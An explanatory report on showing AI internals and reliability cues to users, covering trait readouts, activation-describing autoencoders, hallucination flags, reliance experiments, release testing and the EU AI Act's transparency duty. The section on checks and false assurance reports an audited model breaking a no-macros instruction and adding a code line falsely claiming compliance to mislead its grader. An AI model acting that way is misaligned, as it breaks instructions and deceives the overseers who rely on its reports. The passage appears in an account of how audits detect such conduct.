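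1. Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote five pairs of opposing system prompts, such as one asking for compassion and one asking for detachment. It also wrote 40 situations, such as a friend losing a job.
2. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, responded to every situation under every prompt, giving 400 responses.
3. GPT-4.1 mini rated how strongly each response showed the trait, and the researchers discarded responses that did not match their prompt.
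4. The researchers averaged the activations across the tokens of each response, then across all the responses on each side.
5. They subtracted the negative average from the positive one to get the trait vector.

Suppose a layer had only two activations instead of thousands. Two empathetic responses have average activations of (5, 1) and (7, 3), so their mean is (6, 2). Two detached responses have average activations of (2, −3) and (4, −1), so their mean is (3, −2). The trait vector b is the empathetic mean minus the detached mean, (3, 4).

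To score a new system prompt, the software takes the activations a at its final token and measures how far they extend in the direction of b:

score = (a · b) ÷ ‖b‖

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching numbers in a and b, and ‖b‖ is the length of the trait vector b, which is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing by this length stops a long trait vector from inflating the score. If the new prompt gives a = (2, 1), the score is (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) ÷ 5 = 2. A prompt with activations (6, −2) also scores (18 − 8) ÷ 5 = 2, because the two sets of activations differ only at right angles to the trait vector, which doesn't affect the score.

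Raw scores still had very different ranges for different traits, so Karny and colleagues rescaled them. They had Haiku write 50 prompts per trait that expressed it or its opposite as strongly as possible. They then divided positive scores by the highest score from those prompts, and negative scores by the absolute value of the lowest. If the highest was 5, the new prompt's score of 2 becomes 0.4, and the display shows "empathetic" at 40% and "unempathetic" at 0%. The 40% is relative to that highest score and does not mean that 40% of the chatbot's replies will be empathetic.

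The researchers tested the scores on another set of prompts, which Haiku wrote to express each trait at five levels. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity. It explained 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement and only 34% for hallucination, the trait that matters most for catching false answers.

### More trust, but the same prompts

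In the experiment, 80 people in the United States each wrote a system prompt for a chatbot to offer emotional support. They predicted its traits, then talked to it for up to ten minutes and could revise the prompt at any time. About half of them saw the predicted traits in a circular chart before chatting.

Participants' predictions differed reliably from the scores on 11 of the 15 trait labels that the researchers could analyse. Participants expected the chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and factual than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic. Karny and colleagues treated the scores as the chatbots' actual traits, but the scores are also predictions, made from the prompt, so a difference could be due to an error in the scores.

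The size of the gap also depends on the rescaling. A participant whose prediction is equivalent to 0.7 has overestimated a trait that scores 0.4. If the most extreme calibration prompt had scored 2.5 instead of 5, the same chatbot would have scored 0.8, and the participant would have underestimated the trait. The correlations are more informative. For every label, people who predicted more of a trait tended to have chatbots with higher scores, so they had some idea of what their prompts would do.

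The chart had little effect on what people did. People who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 for those who didn't, and the final chatbots had similar trait scores in both groups. The chart also didn't reliably change how well people thought they could predict unintended behaviour. Still, those who saw it rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness.

After the conversation, people who had seen the chart trusted their chatbot more (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7). The evidence that the chart caused this is weak. That group had also reported somewhat more trust before seeing it, though that earlier difference could have been due to chance. Trust did not change by reliably different amounts in the two groups over the session.

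If the chart did raise trust, the results don't show that the extra trust was deserved. Both groups used the same 3-billion-parameter model and ended up with similar chatbots. The study compared only average trust, not whether people trusted reliable chatbots more than unreliable ones. One participant's experience suggests how a readout might help, though a single case does not outweigh the weak hallucination score. The chart indicated that the chatbot was not prioritising honesty, despite an explicit request to do so, and the chatbot then gave false information.

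### When a readout is ready for users

A readout should meet three conditions before it appears in a product.

| Condition | How a product team could test it | Evidence from the two displays |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts behaviour | Compare readings with what the model then does, using new cases | Changing the User Model changed LLaMa2Chat's answers. Karny and colleagues tested the scores against the traits requested in prompts, not against the chatbots' replies |
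| It holds across contexts | Repeat the test with other topics, users and conversation lengths, and after every model update | The probes learned from synthetic conversations with one model. Shorter prompts got stronger trait scores than longer ones with the same meaning |
| Users grasp its meaning | Show people a reading and ask what they expect the model to do | Neither study tested this directly |

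The dashboard comes closer to meeting them, partly because users can compare its guesses about them with what they know about themselves. They have no similar way to check a reading of the model's honesty. And if a wordier version of a prompt lowers the chatbot's "sycophantic" score without changing its behaviour, the chart gives people a reason to pad their instructions.

### Readouts in plain language

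A newer kind of readout describes activations in sentences, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls particularly accessible to users. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to work as a pair. One copy turns an activation vector into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that text. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction:

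share explained = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction ÷ squared error of always guessing the average vector)

The pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8. Their descriptions helped auditors find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which led the auditors to faulty training examples with translated questions but untranslated answers. The descriptions also have some connection to the model's behaviour. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a half-written couplet, rebuilt the vector and pushed the model's activations in the new direction. The rhyme changed about half the time.

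But the descriptions often contain false details, such as the name of a historical source that does not appear in the model's input. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. A professional auditor can follow that advice, but a chatbot user who sees one fluent sentence probably won't.

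In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Denamganaï proves that a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a truthful description. Suppose the first copy always wrote "Korean" for Russian and "Russian" for Korean, and the second copy reversed the swap. The reconstruction would be just as accurate, but the descriptions would mislead readers.

Denamganaï also tested what a reader can learn from the descriptions, using two open-weight models and about 95 conversations for each. Another language model acted as judge and had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set in which the false ones differed by only one or two claims. On the scoring scale, 0% meant uninformed guessing and 100% meant a perfect ranking. When given the descriptions, the judge scored 12% for one model and about 25% for the other. When given the conversation itself, it scored 92% to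 100%. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation they came from.

Chatbot users can already see the conversation, so a readout is worth adding only if it reveals something the conversation doesn't. Denamganaï tested one such case, in which a hint in the question changed the model's answer, as the lawyer's guess of 30 days did. A linear probe could detect the hint's effect in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned it. A specific warning that the answer may depend on the guess would help the lawyer more than a paragraph about the model's internal state. These tests used fairly small models and an automated judge, so readouts from larger models may do better.

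The computation required is another obstacle. Each description is about 500 tokens long, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reduces part of the work by using one text-writing model to describe several other models, with a small adapter for each. This could make it easier to support a new model, but a product team would still have to test whether the descriptions were true.

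### Live flags for invented details

A live flag has the narrower purpose of marking doubtful details as the model writes them. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) illustrates this with the sentence "The capital of France is Zurich", in which the risk score jumps near "Zurich". On average, the score crossed the warning threshold within about 1.2 tokens of the start of an error.

The method's precision was 71.8%, the share of flagged tokens that belonged to invented names or other details. Its recall was 68.4%, the share of invented tokens that it flagged. For every 100 invented tokens, it would catch about 68 and wrongly flag about 27 tokens that were not invented. False alarms make up a larger share of flags as a model invents fewer details. If invented details became half as common and the method worked equally well, only about 56% of its flags would be right.

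A detector's performance also varies with the responses it checks. In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), a detector called DRIFT has an AUC of 0.90 on one set of responses and 0.59, not far above guessing, on another. Those scores are for whole responses, and *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that probes do worse when they have to locate the exact token. Detection can improve as more of the answer becomes available. *DRIFT* (2026) reports that the detector's AUC rose by 4.9 points between the first 5% of an answer and the complete text. A product could check the finished answer before finalizing its flags, but the user may have read it by then.

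Flags meet the third condition better than personality charts do, because "this name may be invented" tells users what to look up. Users can also check whether the flag was right. But a product that can flag errors can't necessarily offer a "more truthful" slider. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes detected hallucinations, but changing the activations did not correct them. A company may get more from such probes by using them in training, so that users see fewer errors rather than more warnings. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), probes detect invented details during training and grade the model's attempts to correct or retract them.

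### A check on the model or false assurance

The argument for internal displays is that a model's explanations and reasoning traces can be unfaithful. Viégas and Wattenberg add that a readout gives people information that may not be easily available to the model, which would be valuable if a model ever tried to harm them. Anthropic used text readouts in its audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The readouts described that line as a way to mislead whoever was grading the task, a purpose the model's written output never mentioned.

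The opposing argument is that people will take any view inside the model as proof that someone has checked it. An experiment on detecting attacks on drones shows how this could happen, although its displays explained a detector's output rather than showing activations. According to *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), people agreed with the system 74% of the time without explanations, 86% with a dashboard and 89% with a conversational display. They rejected bad advice 57% of the time without explanations, but only 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the conversational display. They also adopted more good advice, but this change was smaller.

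For now, the case for readouts is much stronger for auditors than for the public. Auditors can compare several methods, run new tests and discard a false lead, while most chatbot users see one reading and have to decide what to do. A company could still show users the assumptions they can correct. Viégas and Wattenberg observe that anyone asking for legal advice would want the system to have the right country. Beside the lawyer's appeal deadline, the display could show which country's law the model seems to be applying and let the lawyer change it. Having the chatbot ask for the country would cost less, so a product team should compare the two options before building the readout.

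## Test the design before release and monitor it in use

Published experiments can suggest which designs to try, but results from crowd workers answering quiz questions may not predict what a lawyer will do with an answer about an appeal. A product team therefore has to test its own design, not just the model. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a medical study by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 members of the public. Tested alone, three language models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used whatever sources they normally would. The models are now old, but a newer model's test score would still not measure what people ask or what they do with the reply.

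### When an organisation's adviser is wrong

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed research on AI advisers that represent an organisation, such as an airline's service chatbot or a hospital's medical assistant. They ran no experiments and found few direct studies of what customers do when such an adviser gives made-up information. Most of their evidence comes from related tasks, such as AI-assisted search.

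The review separates reliance from two steps that may come before it, scepticism and verification. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is comparing the answer with another source, though a person can do this and still miss a mistake. By the review's classification, all 18 studies examined reliance, six examined verification and only two examined scepticism. None examined both scepticism and verification, so the review can't establish whether doubting an answer leads people to check it.

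Some studies suggest that a design meant to encourage appropriate trust often doesn't. In one, a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reliably reduce the influence of particular false statements. In another, researchers planted false information in a model's answers and recorded how 77 people worked with them. Those who relied on the model too much often copied whole paragraphs and skipped reading the material first, and they sometimes accepted false information despite hesitating over it. Specific descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail did improve error detection in three kinds of task, whereas the general warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not reliably change how medical students used its advice.

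A general warning may not protect the organisation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### A release procedure

A team can test a change to an interface in seven steps:

1. **Choose the tasks.** Draw questions at random from those users really ask, then add rare ones on which a mistake would be serious.
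2. **Fix the cost of each error.** Before seeing any results, decide how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. The people who would suffer from the mistakes should have a say.
3. **Run a pilot.** Watch a few users work with the design, ask what they think it means and correct any misunderstandings. They should see the product's usual advertising too, since a promise of reliability can cancel out a warning.
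4. **Randomise.** Assign each person to the old or the new design by chance. Mixing the designs for one person could mislead them, because someone who sees warnings on some answers may assume that the others are safe.
5. **Measure behaviour.** Record separately how often people accept right and wrong answers, as in the reliance rates defined earlier.
6. **Decide.** Apply a rule written down before the test.
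7. **Monitor.** Keep measuring after release, when the questions and users will differ from those in the test.

Step 5 requires answers that the team knows to be right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest planting errors in controlled studies and tracking whether people verify the answers, for example by recording clicks on sources. The team should do this with practice cases rather than real clients, and tell participants about the errors afterwards. For advice and planning, Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest waiting days or weeks to see whether people achieved what they wanted. This outcome may be the only usable measure when no answer is clearly correct, although it also depends on luck and other people.

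Satisfaction is a poor substitute for any of these measures. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, people found a search tool based on a language model more satisfying even when it led them to make less accurate decisions.

### When a warning is worth its cost

Suppose a legal assistant's new warning reduces acceptance of right answers from 90% to 85% and acceptance of wrong ones from 60% to 45%. It reduces acceptance of wrong answers three times as much, which looks like a clear success. But if only 5% of the assistant's answers are wrong, 1,000 answers include 950 right ones and 50 wrong ones:

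right acceptances lost = 950 × 0.05 = 47.5

wrong acceptances prevented = 50 × 0.15 = 7.5

The warning is therefore worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is more than 47.5 ÷ 7.5, or about 6.3, times as harmful as failing to use a right one. The same change in behaviour would be more or less useful at other error rates.

| Answers that are wrong | Right acceptances lost per 1,000 answers | Wrong acceptances prevented per 1,000 answers | Cost ratio needed to break even |
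|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 48.75 | 3.75 | 13 |
| 5% | 47.5 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| 25% | 37.5 | 37.5 | 1 |
| 50% | 25 | 75 | 0.33 |

Many of the experiments described earlier used answers that were wrong half the time. At that rate, the warning would be worthwhile even if accepting a wrong answer did only a little over a third as much harm as rejecting a right one. A team that copied the design into a product with a 5% error rate could make its users worse off, even if the original experiment had no flaws.

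A ratio of 6.3 is easy to justify for a missed appeal deadline, because a lawyer who doubts a right answer may lose ten minutes looking up the rule, while one who accepts a wrong answer may lose the client's case. The warning would probably do more harm than good for restaurant recommendations. A product that handles both kinds of question could show the warning only on legal ones, if the software can tell them apart.

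### What should stop a release

The team also needs enough wrong answers in the test. It needs about 170 decisions about wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 60% to 45% at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Detecting the smaller fall from 90% to 85% takes about 680 decisions about right answers in each group. If each person makes several decisions, the team needs more of them, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

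At an error rate of 5%, a group would have to see about 3,400 answers to encounter 170 wrong ones. Making 20% of the answers wrong reduces this to 850. The team can then apply the measured acceptance rates to the product's real error rate, as in the table. This assumes that people behave the same way when errors are rarer, so part of the test should use the real rate.

Suppose a test of this size finds exactly the changes in the example, and the team has decided that a wrong acceptance costs 20 times as much as a lost right one. Taking the cost of a lost right acceptance as one unit, the saving per 1,000 answers is

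(7.5 × 20) − 47.5 = 102.5 units

The margin of error is about 110 units, so the true result could be anywhere from a loss of 8 units to a saving of 213. The test is big enough to show that the warning changes behaviour, but slightly too small to show that it is worth having. The team should collect more data before adding the warning for everyone.

A team should not release a redesign only because it improves results on average. The redesign might help with thousands of routine questions but also lead people to accept more wrong drug doses, so the team should set a separate limit on any increase in the most serious mistakes. Higher trust ratings should not override this limit. If the limit is a rise of two percentage points, and the test shows a rise of one point with a plausible range from −4 to +6, the team should stop the release. Reporting "no significant difference" would be misleading,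 because the test has not ruled out a rise three times the limit.

### What conversation logs show

After release, conversation logs can cover far more exchanges than an experiment. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 exchanges from two public collections, ShareChat and WildChat. Each exchange consisted of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of them, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that someone could check.

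Among these qualifying answers, 31.9% appealed to an outside authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. Whether an answer appealed to authority was almost unrelated to whether it contained an address. The 31.9% is probably too high, because in a small audit only about two-thirds of the phrases the software flagged were real appeals to authority. Correcting for this would reduce the ratio of appeals to addresses from 24 to 1 to about 16 to 1. The 1.33% may be too low as a measure of what users saw, because the saved records may omit links. Perplexity usually displays links, but only 0.5% of its answers in the records contained an address.

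Biswas and Lin had a language model classify the users' replies. "Where does it say that?" counted as checking, and "The notice says Monday" as challenging. Users visibly checked or challenged 28.7% of the qualifying answers. A human reviewer examined 200 replies with each label and agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging ones. Nobody measured how many checking or challenging replies the model missed.

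In one study, users were slightly more likely to question an answer if it expressed uncertainty. In technical conversations, they asked for confirmation more often and objected less often when an answer was uncertain. The study was observational, so the hedging may not have caused these differences. Models may hedge more on difficult questions, and users might have questioned those answers anyway.

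Conversations also vary widely around the average. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, users questioned about 71% of the answers or more. A product team could read a sample of these conversations to find out whether the chatbot supplied the missing evidence or just repeated itself.

### What logs cannot show

The 28.7% is not an estimate of how often people check chatbot answers. In these data, someone who looks up an answer without saying so and then asks the next question counts as accepting it. The data also don't include clicks on sources or people who read an answer and leave, since those people send no reply to classify.

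The number of replies that question or correct an answer also doesn't show whether users challenged the answers that were wrong. If 5% of the answers were wrong, users could have questioned all of them or none, and the total could be the same. "Are you sure?" counts as checking even if the answer was correct, and a user's correction may itself be mistaken. If such replies become less common after a redesign, the answers may have improved or users may have become less careful. Users seemed to become less careful when Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues added explanations.

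The conversations date from 2023 to 2025, and people had chosen to share them, so they may not represent current use. A company's own logs can supply some of the missing information by recording which links the interface displayed, which ones people opened and what they copied or exported. The team still has to grade a random sample of answers to measure accuracy. It can then calculate acceptance rates separately for right and wrong answers and ask some of the users whether they checked elsewhere. These steps collect more personal data, so the team should keep only what the test needs.

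Complaints and trust surveys are less useful, because users often don't know that an answer was wrong. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who used language models, 14% were unsure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination. About half said that learning about hallucinations had not changed their trust, while 31% reported a significant loss. The survey relied on self-reports and didn't observe whether those who lost trust checked answers more often.

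### Retest after a model update

A model update can make a successful design unsuitable even if the interface stays the same. If an update halves the legal assistant's error rate from 5% to 2.5%, the warning is justified only when accepting a wrong answer is at least 13 times as bad as failing to accept a correct one, up from 6.3 times before the update. A team that considers it ten times as bad should have used the warning before the update and should remove it afterwards.

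That calculation assumes that users still accept 45% of wrong answers when they see the warning. But an update may correct the obvious mistakes and leave the convincing ones, so that users accept a larger share of the wrong answers that remain. An update can also change how often the model guesses, which differs greatly between models. A confidence signal that worked for the old version may need a new cut-off. Users also bring habits from the old version. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend telling users about changes to a model so that they know when to adjust their expectations.

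Repeating the full user test after every update would be expensive, so a team could first test the model without users. It can keep a private set of questions, have experts grade the new version's answers, and measure again how well the confidence signal separates right answers from wrong ones. If the results barely change, releasing the update to a small random group of users may be enough. If the error rate or the kind of error changes, the team should repeat the user test. It should also record the model version with every answer so it can tell which version made a mistake. No one seems to have published a user test repeated before and after an update, so teams still have to judge how large a change should trigger a retest.

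### When the output is an agent's long piece of work

An AI agent can carry out a task in many steps and return a finished product, such as a legal memo with 40 citations. If each citation has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so about a third of such memos would contain at least one wrong citation. Recording only whether the lawyer accepted the memo would not distinguish a memo with one wrong citation from a worthless one.

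Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring which parts of a long answer people accept, and how much they change it. For the memo, a team could insert a false citation and a misread case, remove a counterargument, and record how many of these errors the lawyer finds before sending it. The test needs the missing counterargument because a person who checks every sentence can still overlook an omission. Counting the changed words would be a poor measure of how well the lawyer checked the memo, since correcting a false citation may take only a few words while a harmless change of style takes hundreds.

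The test also needs a realistic time limit. If looking up a citation takes two minutes, checking all 40 would take 80 minutes. A lawyer with 20 minutes can check ten, and ten chosen at random would include any given false citation only 25% of the time. A good interface should improve on that by directing the lawyer to the doubtful citations. To measure the improvement, the team can give another group the same memo and the same amount of time, but without that guidance.

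Some of an agent's mistakes are actions, such as sending an email or filing a document. It may be too late if the user only finds the mistake in the final report, so the test should record whether they caught it before the agent acted. One approval may also cover several actions with very different consequences, which changes how to calculate the harm from mistakes. None of the reliance experiments described so far had people review a long piece of work by an agent, so their acceptance rates are weak evidence of how well people would review such work.

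### What EU law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to design them so that people know they are interacting with AI. The duty does not apply when this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or to some law-enforcement systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe the duty's purpose as helping people make informed decisions, avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust.

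The duty itself does little to achieve this. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a single prominent notice before the first interaction, such as "You are interacting with an AI system", will usually be enough. A notice only in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling the chatbot an "assistant". Reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, including legal, financial and health advice. The Commission also wants agents to identify themselves at key steps, such as when a user authorises an action, and to disclose whom they are acting for.

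Article 50 does not require a chatbot's provider to publish its error rate, show its confidence, link to evidence or test whether users rely on it appropriately. A legal chatbot that invented one citation in five could comply by displaying a banner that says it is an AI, which a lawyer who had deliberately opened an AI product would already know.

Providers of generative AI must also add machine-readable marks to its output. The marks help software recognise AI-generated content, but they don't indicate whether the content is true. The European Union's grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December 2026. The amendment to the Act that set this grace period also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Most high-risk systems released before those dates will come under the requirements only if their design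 changes significantly, so a company planning a major update will have to consider its legal effect as well as its effect on users.

A company can put more in its notice than the law requires. It could tell the lawyer: "You are using an AI system. It is much less accurate on recent law." Warnings about a specific weakness have better experimental support than general warnings. The company would have to test this warning too, and revise it when the model changed.
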